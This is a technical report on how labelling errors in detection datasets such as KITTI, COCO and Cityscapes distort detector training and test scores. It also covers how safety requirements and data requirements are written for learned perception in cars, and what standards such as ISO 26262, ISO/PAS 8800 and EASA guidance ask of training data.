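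The researchers suggest that DETR needs a lot of data and did worse with fewer boxes, or that the wrong boxes somehow helped it to generalise. The evidence for both explanations is weak, since they used one small data set. One of the researchers drew the labels for the version with every identifiable vehicle. Training and test labels from the same person share that person's habits, which can raise a score even where the habits are wrong. But this version also gave the best results on the test labels drawn by the strict rules, so shared habits are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

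### Why some studies find so little harm

Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, removed 30% of the labels and were surprised by how well detectors still performed. But Schubert and colleagues cite a dental study in which labels of the wrong size clearly reduced a network's ability to find tartar on X-rays. *FMG-Det* (2025) also concludes that performance "degrades significantly" if boxes are not carefully placed. Differences in the experiments can explain much of the disagreement.

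The error rate is sometimes lower than it sounds. Chan and colleagues first put one error in each of 10% of the traffic photographs and found no significant change. With about seven labels per photograph, only 1.4% of the labels were wrong. Schubert and colleagues mixed different types of error at a total rate of 20%, and a quarter of these errors were missing labels. By the formula above, removing 5% of the labels lowers a score of 0.65 only to 0.62.

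Average precision depends only on the order of the scores. If 30% of the labels are missing at random, every ideal score falls by 30% but the order stays the same, so the ideal mAP does not change. However, a car's detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss many more people. A study that measures mAP can therefore correctly report that a detector tolerates missing labels, even though a developer who keeps the old threshold would install a much worse detector.

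Random deletion also harms a detector less than real annotators' omissions do. It removes labels from clear and unclear pedestrians alike, so the detector still has plenty of examples of each. In real data, small or partly hidden people may be missing labels far more often than the data set's average.

The effect of labelling errors also depends on the detector and its loss function. In 2021, researchers removed boxes from training images and compared the ordinary logarithmic loss with focal loss, which multiplies that loss by the error raised to the power γ. With suitable settings, detectors could tolerate up to 50% missing labels. Focal loss was more sensitive to missing labels than logarithmic loss, but a higher γ made it more robust.

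Focal loss might be sensitive to missing labels because it increases their influence relative to correctly labelled background. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to a pedestrian whom nobody labelled and 0.1 to a patch of real background. The ordinary loss is 2.30 for the pedestrian and 0.105 for the background, a ratio of about 22. Focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies the first by 0.9² and the second by 0.1², so the ratio rises to about 1,770. A higher γ should be worse by this calculation, but the researchers found the opposite, so this cannot be the full explanation.

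In the trials by Chan and colleagues, focal loss worked well with missing labels, but its scores were lower to begin with. On the traffic photographs, before any alteration, Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 34.6 with the ordinary loss and 30.6 with focal loss. With missing labels, focal loss avoided false alarms partly by detecting less, so it also found fewer real objects, which is a poor trade-off for automatic braking.

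Studies also disagree about which type of detector is more robust. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two-stage detectors as more robust to missing labels than one-stage ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that one-stage detectors are more robust on images with many objects. But their one-stage detectors already scored much higher on the traffic photographs before anyone altered a label, which may explain part of their apparent robustness.

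An experiment by Yang and colleagues may be the most useful one for developers with a fixed budget. They compared many partly labelled images with fewer fully labelled ones, keeping the number of labelled objects equal. The fully labelled images gave better detectors on both Pascal VOC and COCO, even when training on the partly labelled ones used the corrected loss. However, all the images came from the same source, so leaving some out reduced variety only slightly. If the extra images are the only ones with snow, labelling them partly may be better than leaving them out.

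Newer methods try to filter out bad labels during training. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trains a YOLO detector on labels produced by another network. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects labels with a low loss for the other to learn from. Like the automatic deletion of suspicious labels, this filter may drop correct labels of wheelchair users.

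### A recall of 95% that is really 86.9%

Errors in test labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and 180 of them have no label. (By their stricter count, Penquitt and colleagues put missing and misplaced pedestrian labels in part of KITTI at 18%.) The detector finds 95% of the labelled pedestrians. The others are harder to see, and it finds half of them:

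| | With label | Without label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Found | 779 | 90 | 869 |
| Recall | 95% | 50% | 86.9% |

The developers see only the first column and report a recall of 95%. The test counts the 90 unlabelled people the detector found as false alarms. If the detector also produced 31 real false alarms, its measured precision is 779/900, or 86.6%, while its true precision is 869/900, or 96.6%. The test therefore overstates the detector's recall and understates its precision.

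Both distortions lead developers to set the confidence threshold too high. If they want a precision of 95%, they will raise the threshold even though the detector already meets the target. The detector will then miss more people, but the measured recall will be too high to worry them.

The errors can also lead them to choose the wrong detector. Suppose another detector finds the same 779 labelled people and 80% of the unlabelled ones, with the same 31 real false alarms. Its true recall is 92.3%, compared with 86.9% for the first. But its measured recall is the same 95%, and its measured precision is only 81.7%, so it looks worse in the test.

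If annotators had missed the 180 people at random, the detector would find about 95% of them too. The measured recall would be correct, but 171 detections of real people would count as false alarms. Random omissions in a test set therefore mainly distort precision, while systematic ones distort recall as well.

Labelling errors are hardest to notice when the training and test sets share them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people in a test set are on scooters, and people on scooters are unlabelled in both sets. A detector that finds 95% of the others and none of the 50 has a measured recall of 95% but a true recall of about 90%. If another detector does recognise people on scooters, up to 50 of its correct detections are counted as false alarms, so the developers will prefer the detector that misses them.

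Wrong classes and misplaced boxes in the test labels limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. If 1% of the labels have the wrong class and another 3% have a box whose IoU with the correct box is below 0.5, a perfect detector gets a recall and a precision of 96%. A detector that scores higher has learned to repeat some of the annotators' mistakes. Labels without a visible object also lower recall. When the KITTI MoSeg researchers deleted such labels from the test set, the same detectors all scored higher.

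Researchers most often score pedestrian detectors by the log-average miss rate, according to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025). This score combines both kinds of failure by averaging the miss rate over a range of false alarms per image. If the 1,000 pedestrians above appear in 500 images, the 90 wrongly counted detections alone come to 0.18 false alarms per image. To measure the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per image, the tester has to raise the threshold until some of these detections disappear, and detections of labelled people may disappear too. Losing those makes the score worse, while leaving the other 90 unlabelled people out of the count makes it better. Published scores are often close together. Five of the detectors the paper compares have miss rates between 10.6% and 11.0%, a difference that a few wrong labels could easily produce.

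### Six detectors on corrected labels

In their 2026 recheck, Penquitt and colleagues scored six detectors first on the original labels and then on their own. They counted only objects for which the soft label gave one class at least 80%. The table shows the mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Detector | Pascal VOC | COCO | Cityscapes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 80.0 → 73.8 | 56.9 → 52.1 | 34.2 → 43.8 | 29.2 → 39.4 |
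| RT-DETR-L | 70.3 → 64.2 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 38.2 → 42.5 | 78.5 → 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.4 → 67.4 | 51.7 → 47.8 | 38.1 → 44.4 | 74.7 → 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.2 → 55.6 | 47.1 → 43.1 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 |
| YOLOv8-World | 69.6 → 65.4 | 44.5 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 30.4 | 19.9 → 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 52.8 → 49.2 | 28.7 → 28.6 | 11.6 → 13.8 | 9.3 → 9.6 |

Every score fell on the two collections of everyday photographs, mostly by four to seven points. The researchers attribute this to small objects that the old labels left out and the detectors miss.

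Scores changed more on KITTI. RT-DETR, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, which had trained on KITTI's own labels, lost more than half of their scores. The other three detectors, which find objects by their written names, scored slightly or clearly higher. A detector that trains on KITTI's labels in the usual way learns to treat cars and people in the "don't care" areas as background. Testing on the original labels could not reveal this because they also leave those objects unlabelled.

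The added objects probably do not account for the full drop. In the KITTI images used for testing, the recheck raised the number of labelled objects from 8,008 to 13,797 (counting those with a soft label above 0.5). If RT-DETR had found none of the new ones and nothing else had changed, its score would have fallen from 78.5 to roughly 45, not to 27.3. Differences in how the boxes were drawn may explain part of the rest, because even small ones can lower the score at IoU thresholds as high as 0.95.

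All the scores rose on Cityscapes, but corrected labelling errors may not account for the whole increase. The recheck added many bicycles, so some earlier false alarms became correct detections. But it also reduced the number of cars in the test images from 4,667 to 4,074, mainly by leaving out difficult cars that annotators could not agree on, which made the test easier.

The new labels changed the ranking of the detectors more on street scenes than on photographs, where only detectors with adjacent ranks swapped places. On KITTI, Grounding DINO rose from fourth to first and RT-DETR fell from first to second. On Cityscapes, Grounding DINO rose from fourth to second and RT-DETR fell from first to third. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the ranking remains largely stable, which is fair for the photographs but overstates the stability on street scenes. A developer who chose a detector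 for a car by its score on the old KITTI labels might have chosen differently with the new ones.

Even corrected labels give only one class for each object, including objects about which people disagree. Penquitt and colleagues therefore compared the detectors' class probabilities with the annotators' votes, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 70% of annotators see a pedestrian and 30% a rider, and the detector gives 95% and 5%, the distance is 0.25. For objects in COCO that the detectors had located correctly, the average distance ranged from 0.25 for Faster R-CNN to 0.75 for OWL-ViT. Four of the other five detectors had a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN on the corrected labels, so the detector with the best score is not necessarily the one that best reflects people's doubts. In a preliminary experiment,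 training on the votes themselves improved the agreement only slightly, which the researchers attribute to loss functions designed for single-answer labels.

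## Which requirements can be written for a learned perception component?

Even with perfect labels, a test score is only useful if it can be compared with a requirement. Someone has to decide whether a recall of 92% is enough for an automatic brake, and whether the detector may miss the same person in ten images in a row. Without a full specification, developers can still write conditions that every output must meet, limits on how often the detector may fail, and rules for the data.

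Salay and Czarnecki want ISO 26262 to require a partial specification and a specification of the data sets for training and testing. Both cover only outputs that matter for safety. For example, if a brake reacts to every bounding box regardless of its class, the developers need not treat the classes as rigorously as the boxes.

### Conditions on every output

A partial specification of a component F can consist of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output:

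for every input x: if x meets the precondition, then x and F(x) together meet the postcondition

A requirement can permit several outputs for the same input. For example, it could state that if the lidar measures no surface within 50 metres (the precondition), the component must report no pedestrian within 50 metres (the postcondition). Engineers can check this without defining a pedestrian, but it doesn't determine what the component should report when the lidar does measure a surface within that distance.

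If the component only answers yes or no, the postcondition can take two forms:

x meets the sufficient condition ⇒ F(x) = yes

F(x) = yes ⇒ x meets the necessary condition

The difference between a sufficient and a necessary condition matters for wheelchair users. Standing on two legs is only a sufficient condition, so it does not determine the answer for someone who is sitting. If a developer mistakenly treated it as a necessary condition, the component would have to output "no" for every wheelchair user. The height limit of 8 feet is a necessary condition, and it excludes lamp posts but nobody who is sitting.

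Invariants compare two outputs. If g is a change to the image that should make no difference, such as moving the pedestrian one pixel to the right, then

F(g(x)) = F(x)

If the image shifts by one pixel, a component that only reports whether there is a pedestrian should give the same output, but a detector should also move its box by one pixel. Salay and Czarnecki call this more general condition an equivariant, F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)), where F is the component, g is the change to the image x, and g′ is the matching change to the output. They also suggest invariants for changes in snow, light, season and clutter.

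Such a formula leads to a contradiction when applied repeatedly. After 1,280 one-pixel moves, the pedestrian has left an image 1,280 pixels wide, but the formula still requires the component to detect them. The invariant therefore needs a precondition, such as that the whole person stays in the image. An invariant for snow also needs a limit, because heavy enough snow can hide a person completely.

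Other knowledge applies only to large numbers of outputs. For example, the heights of pedestrians follow a roughly known distribution. If almost nobody in a training set is shorter than 1.4 metres, the set probably lacks children, but the distribution can't show that any single bounding box is wrong.

### From the training set to the moving car

Developers can use these conditions before they train the network. A "pedestrian" label with an estimated height of 3 metres violates the necessary condition, so someone should check it. The sufficient condition helps developers decide which data to collect. The specification doesn't determine how to classify people who don't meet this condition, such as wheelchair users or someone lying in the road, so the network has to learn about them from examples.

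An invariant can also guide the choice of network. Salay and Czarnecki recommend convolutional networks where position should not matter, because these process every part of an image the same way. Developers can also add a penalty for violating the invariant to the training loss, such as the square of F(g(x)) − F(x), where F is now the network's score. If a pedestrian scores 0.9 in the original image and 0.5 with added snow, the penalty is 0.16. The penalty makes violations rarer on the training images but doesn't rule them out on other images.

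Invariants can be tested without labels. A team can add snow to 10,000 unlabelled images and count how often the output changes. But a detector that never reports a person passes this test, so the team still needs labelled images to measure recall.

In operation, the car can check each output against the conditions. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian 12 metres ahead in a box 200 pixels high. With a focal length of 720 pixels, that person would be 3.3 metres tall, which violates the height limit. Salay and Czarnecki treat a violation as a sign of a fault that can trigger an intervention. Deleting the box would be the wrong intervention here, because the distance may be the faulty value. If the person is really 6 metres away, they are 1.67 metres tall and in more danger than the car had calculated.

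### Limits taken from human eyesight

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using human performance to set how much snow, blur or similar image change a component must tolerate. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it should not affect the component's answers either.

Using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, they chose eight changes that a program can apply at any strength. To compare these on one scale, they defined the visual change Δ. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and otherwise 1 − VIF. VIF is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for an image as good as the original and approaches 0 as the image gets worse.

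About 2,000 people, recruited online, then saw images for 0.2 seconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each change there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same image. The researchers sorted the altered images by Δ and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They also looked for the point at which people's answers no longer reliably matched those for the originals. These are four of the eight results for photographs from ImageNet:

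| Change | Δ up to which accuracy holds | Δ up to which answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each limit becomes a requirement. For frost, a network must be at least as accurate on all images with Δ up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. For Δ up to 0.91, it must also keep its answers at least as often as it does under the slightest changes, which can be checked without labels.

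Hu and colleagues tested 13 published networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failures were narrow. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with added noise. Given the measurement uncertainty, it would have needed about 100.5% on the noisy images to pass, so this test was too small to confirm success. The failures were clearer on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, where altered contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4% to 91.3%. Hu and colleagues also found a weakness that an existing benchmark, which applies each change at five fixed strengths, had missed. The network that scored best on the benchmark's compressed images came only fifth of seven when the researchers compared how much accuracy each network lost.

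The first requirement compares a network's accuracy on altered images with its own accuracy on the originals, so a bad network can pass. In the researchers' example, a network meets the requirement by recognising one of three original images and a third of the altered ones. The limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy becomes statistically significant. A driver often has longer to look than a 0.2-second glance.

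The limits do not carry over to other kinds of image either. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The developers of a pedestrian detector would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians from their own camera. This is feasible, since 5,000 glances at altered images take only 1,000 seconds of viewing time for each change.

### Four kinds of data requirement

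The second document Salay and Czarnecki ask for concerns the data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and others, gives the most detailed instructions for it. Under AMLAS, developers first translate the safety requirements for the component into requirements on the network's performance and robustness, then derive data requirements from these. The data requirements must cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

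Relevance means the data match the intended use. One example is the requirement that the camera position in every image be representative of the position on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views. Completeness means the data cover a list of measurable conditions. For a car that drives at all hours, the list could include sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and streets with street lights.

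Accuracy concerns the labels. Suppose the detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. Because a person has width, the developers have to define which point counts as that position. The example in the AMLAS guidance uses the part of the body closest to the roadway. If half the annotators instead marked the middle of a person 60 centimetres wide, their labels would differ from the others by 30 centimetres, more than half the tolerance. The procedure for settling disagreements also matters. The guidance cites a medical study in which the same network made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

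Balance concerns the distribution of examples. A data set with equal numbers in each class can still be unbalanced in other ways. The guidance gives the example of a DeepMind network that predicts acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data.

Balance can conflict with relevance. A representative data set has very few wheelchair users, so including as many wheelchair users as other people makes it unrepresentative. AMLAS leaves the choice to the developers but requires them to justify it in writing. They must also justify known gaps, such as when they can't film young children running in front of fast cars. A written justification lets an assessor see the gap, but the detector may still fail in those cases.

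AMLAS also requires a third data set, separate from the development data and the developers' own test data. The people who collect it look for realistic cases that could make the network fail. They keep these cases from the developers, who might otherwise train the network to pass them specifically.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency brake. Shahbeigi and Hawkins list it as one of several applications of AMLAS. They also point out that AMLAS, which Hawkins co-wrote, gives no detailed method for writing the requirements.

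### From a pedestrian crossing to a data set

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through a complete chain for a self-driving car with a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. The car's ODD consists of UK roads in daylight, in variable weather. In shortened form, the chain is:

| Level | Requirement |
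|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. |
| Vehicle | The car stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. |
| Detector: performance | When the car is 50 metres away, the detector finds everyone on the crossing or within 1 metre of it, places them within 50 centimetres, and misses nobody in more than one of five images. |
| Detector: robustness | It does this in every situation within the ODD and despite certain defined faults in other components. |
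| Data: relevance | Images show roads from a car's viewpoint, with UK crossings, and match the car's own camera in format and position. |
| Data: completeness | Images cover a sufficient range of surroundings, pedestrians, distances, partly hidden people and effects of faults. |
| Data: accuracy | Every pedestrian has a label. Each box contains the whole person and is at most 10% larger than necessary. |
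| Data: balance | No relevant class or feature is under-represented. |

A team can use the chain to judge whether a data set suits the purpose. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 24 pixels high at 50 metres. KITTI's guidelines set a minimum of 25 pixels, so a team that trained on KITTI would lack labels for many of the people the detector has to find.

Writing down the reason for a requirement also lets a reviewer check its numbers. Gauerhof and colleagues explain the 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h if the car loses about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, the car stops in 3 seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which takes only 25 metres. Stopping in 50 metres would fit a loss of 10 km/h per second. Either the braking rate is wrong or the 50 metres includes an unexplained margin. The discrepancy is harmless if the requirement keeps the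 longer distance.

The limit of one missed image in five is ambiguous. If it applies to any five images in a row, the detector never misses the same person in two consecutive images. If it is an average, the detector may miss someone in 30 of 150 images, and those 30 could be consecutive. The car would then drive for a second, or almost 17 metres at 60 km/h, without detecting them. The researchers justify the limit by noting that the next component ignores changes in a single image, which suggests they mean the stricter version.

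The chain is weakest at the data requirements for completeness. All five use the word "sufficient" without giving a number, so two teams could collect very different data and both claim to meet them. JAAD, the public dataset on which Gauerhof and colleagues evaluated their requirements, illustrates the problem. According to the AMLAS guidance, it has detailed labels and a wide range of poses but a limited range of crossing types, so a developer may have to justify using it.

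To keep the example simple, the researchers assume that people cross the road only at the crossing. The design of the Uber car in Tempe relied on a similar assumption. The researchers at least write theirs down, so a reviewer can reject it before the car drives on a public road.

### The lane-centring study

The crossing study doesn't derive a permitted failure rate from the hazard. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to derive one in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, for a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker calculates the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers.

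The researchers allow the car to leave its safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive the perception requirement that the error in the car's sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. The tracker may bridge a gap in the detections for 0.94 seconds, or 94 images, which implies 100 images a second. At the assumed speed of 31 metres per second, the car travels 44 metres during 143 images.

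They found the EARS sentence templates too limited for the network's component, so they added fields for the measured quantity, its limit, the number of images, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. The network must have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910, a precision above 0.995 and a mean squared position error below 0.66 metres.

The chain breaks between the 143 images and the 0.889. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors in consecutive images are linked and use a growth factor of 1.05. They conclude that the error rate p must be below 0.027, which matches this calculation for 143 wrong images in a row:

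p · 1.05p · 1.05²p · … · 1.05¹⁴²p < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

With p = 0.027, the 76th factor is already greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. If every factor is capped at 1, p can be as high as about 0.24. The researchers' figure of 0.027 gives a required accuracy of 0.973. They then lower the requirement to 0.889, which permits four times as many errors, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results. They publish no calculation for this step and leave the full derivations to later work.

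The accuracy requirement adds nothing, because any network with a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 has an accuracy above 0.905. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

The study also proposes dividing the ODD into smaller domains, such as sunny highways and rainy highways, and applying the targets in each. This would prevent good results in the sun from hiding failures in the rain. Engineers would leave out conditions that don't affect the network, perhaps air temperature, and record that they did so. The researchers did not train or test a network, and they left the data requirements to future work.

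### Starting from failures

Bennaceur and colleagues developed a framework called REAL, which uses failures to find missing requirements. They connected a YOLOv5 detector, trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, to a programmed brake in a driving simulator. A search program varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, favouring scenarios that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

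The researchers then decide whether each failure is valid, meaning that it occurred within the intended conditions. They rejected extreme fog as unrealistic but counted failures in 50% fog. They trace each valid failure to an "obstacle", a condition that prevents the system from meeting a goal. The detector consistently missed children, and its other failures involved poor contrast, cluttered backgrounds or fog. The obstacle "pedestrian too small" contradicts the goal of detecting every pedestrian, while fog contradicts the assumption that pedestrians are visible. Engineers can respond by changing the software S, the assumptions D or the requirement R in the formula D, S ⊨ R.

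The researchers tried four changes to the software:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | mAP rose from 47 to 55, but braking at short distances was still late |
| Further training with 1,000 labelled children | Collisions with children in the failed scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training with 50 examples of failures | Hardly any improvement |
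| Gentle braking from a confidence of 30%, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

The paper attributes the larger network's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels only 2 centimetres in the extra time, so there was probably another cause. The result in fog is also less certain than it looks, because the repeat may have had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, as the original test did. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The images of the 1,000 children came from the same simulator, so the detector may have learned what simulated children look like.

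The fourth change is promising because it leaves the network unchanged, but Bennaceur and colleagues don't report its rate of needless braking. They also make the requirements more explicit by adding limits on visibility and thresholds for confidence and processing time, but they don't derive the 30% and 85% from a tolerable collision rate, so the trace from failure to repair doesn't extend to the hazard.

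The researchers acknowledge that they grouped the failures by hand, involved no real stakeholders and did not compare REAL with any other process. The improvements come from known techniques such as further training, and an engineer might have chosen the same ones without the framework.

### How much do the requirements settle?

One objection to partial specifications is that they leave most of the detector's behaviour open. A detector that never reports anybody meets every invariant and every necessary condition. Only the sufficient condition excludes it, and that condition uses words such as "leg" that nobody can define in pixels. Shahbeigi and Hawkins concede that it is hard to decide when a partial specification is enough, and they want monitoring in operation to cover what the specification leaves out.

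Monitoring can detect bounding boxes that violate a condition, but if the detector overlooks a wheelchair user, there is no box to check. To catch that error, the car needs a second source of information, such as a lidar that measures an object where the detector reports nothing. Partial specifications can therefore help exclude particular errors, but the evidence that the detector finds people still has to come from tests on labelled images.

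Critics can also call the numerical targets arbitrary. One example in the AMLAS guidance requires the component to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and gives no reason for the figure. Deriving a target only partly solves this problem, because the derivation starts from a chosen level of acceptable risk, such as one failure in 100 million hours. But regulators and the public can debate that choice, whereas hardly anyone can judge an accuracy of 0.889 directly. A derivation also exposes mistakes, as it did with the braking distance and the probabilities above 1. Until someone corrects those mistakes, 0.889 deserves no more trust than a figure with no derivation.

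A third difficulty is that completeness requires a reference list, which may itself be incomplete. Lists from outside the project help, since the entries in a general checklist such as CV-HAZOP were not chosen to suit one team's recordings. REAL can add to a list after a failure, but its search program only combines features that someone has already entered. The experiments varied size, clothing and weather, so they could not have revealed a problem with wheelchair users. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim completeness, and they mention a falling pedestrian and a dog in the road as cases that would require an extension.

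### When one network drives the car

All these requirements assume a component that detects pedestrians or lane markings. In an end-to-end design, one network maps sensor data directly to steering and braking. Salay and Czarnecki exclude such networks from their analysis and assume that machine learning is used only for individual components of a designed system.

The vehicle requirement at the top of the crossing chain still applies, because Gauerhof and colleagues wrote it without reference to the technology. The car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and testers can check this in a simulator or on a test track. The detector requirements no longer apply, because they limit missed boxes to one in five images and position errors to 50 centimetres, and this network outputs neither boxes nor positions. If the car doesn't stop, testers can't tell from the network's output whether it overlooked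 the person or misjudged the situation. Developers can train the network to output boxes as well, but the braking may not depend on them.

Engineers can still write conditions on the car's actions. For example, if the lidar measures an obstacle less than 10 metres ahead and the car is moving faster than 5 km/h, the output must be full braking. A separate, programmed monitor can enforce this rule, but it also brakes for harmless objects such as a plastic bag.

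Fewer invariants hold for a component that controls the car than for one that only classifies objects. Snow should not change whether an object counts as a pedestrian, but it should change how the car drives, because the road is slippery. Mirroring the image should reverse the steering on an empty lane, but not at a junction where the law requires traffic to keep to one side. Finding the limits that people tolerate would also require new experiments, in which participants brake or steer instead of choosing between "car" and "not car".

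The four kinds of data requirement still apply, but accuracy means something different. If the network learns by imitating human drivers, the label for each image is what the driver did. When a driver fails to stop for someone waiting at a crossing, the recording contains a labelling error. Developers cannot find this error by checking bounding boxes; they need a written rule for when a driver should have stopped.

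## What do safety standards and laws ask of training data?

Suppose a carmaker sells the automatic brake in Sweden. The detector's training and test images contain no snow, and one woman half hidden behind a parked van is not labelled. The detector's test score reveals neither problem, so the carmaker may look for them only if a standard or law requires it.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and several of those for machine learning are new or unfinished. The newest for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. It already lists this first edition as due for revision. ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part with general requirements in March 2026, according to its catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial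 intelligence — Part 2*.

In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's working group lists 31 December 2026 as the target date for the draft. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development, so the standard's rules on data may change.

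### A hazard without a fault

ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions. A detector that overlooks people in snow has not malfunctioned, because it runs as its developers built it. A requirements engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the standard does not cover whether the data are correct and representative.

The hazard rating can exempt a perception component from most of ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on a motorway. A learned component checks whether the car is on one. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may leave its lane and hit something. The researchers, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, rated this hazard QM, partly because the driver remains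 responsible. ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality control for hazards with that rating.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without any fault, either because a system cannot cope with a situation or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The same hazard needs further risk assessment under this standard, since it could injure people and the driver could not always prevent the injury. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI.

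The example is also relevant to the missing snow. The carmaker could exclude snow from the operational design domain (ODD) instead of recording in winter. The car would then need a component that recognises snow and switches the function off. If that component is learned and its training images also contain no snow, it has the same gap in its training data.

### Who has to notice the missing snow?

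ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, has a two-page annex on training. It recommends looking for sources of bias in the data, including poor coverage of routes and driving conditions. The annex is "informative", so developers can ignore it and still claim to follow the document. ISO 21448 (2022) requires data sets to approximate the real world well but, as Sahu and Carlan point out, contains no practical guidance on collecting such data.

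ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific. It sets out nine properties of a safe data set, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete data set covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. The paper's example of an incomplete data set is one without night images for a system that will operate at night.

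The specification also calls for two-way links between each safety requirement for the AI and the matching data requirements. An assessor can start from "brake for pedestrians in snow" and check whether a data requirement supports it before anyone has trained a network. Developers are also supposed to analyse the data set for hazards. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest, among other methods, checking it against guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", which would lead a team to consider "no snow" and "less snow than in use".

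In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for early applicants while standards are still in preparation. The guidance is not binding, but EASA bases special conditions for individual projects on it, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. Under the guidance, applicants must write down quality requirements for their training, validation and test data and confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), as *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains. Data are representative if their distribution matches the one prescribed for the input space, and EASA expects applicants to check this with statistical goodness-of-fit tests.

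Such a test would reveal the missing snow in the brake's data if the developers had prescribed a realistic share of snow images. If 5% of 10,000 images should show snow, the expected count is 500, and chance cannot explain a count of zero. But if a condition should appear in only 0.02% of the images, the expected count is two, and a correctly drawn sample will contain none about 14% of the time. The data can then pass as representative even though the condition is absent.

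This is why EASA treats completeness separately. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA requires evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into hypercubes, which are boxes with one dimension per condition, so that developers can count the examples in each box. The paper calls this a significant engineering hurdle when there are many dimensions. The earlier example, with eight attributes of four values each, has 65,536 boxes, so putting just ten images in each would take 655,360 images, even if they were spread perfectly evenly.

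Two further standards leave more decisions to their users. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, consists largely of topics that a safety case must address, including training data. A developer has to argue that the data are acceptable, and an independent assessor reviews the argument. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published from 2024 onwards, applies to data for machine learning in any industry. It defines measures of data quality and processes for managing it, but its users decide which values are good enough.

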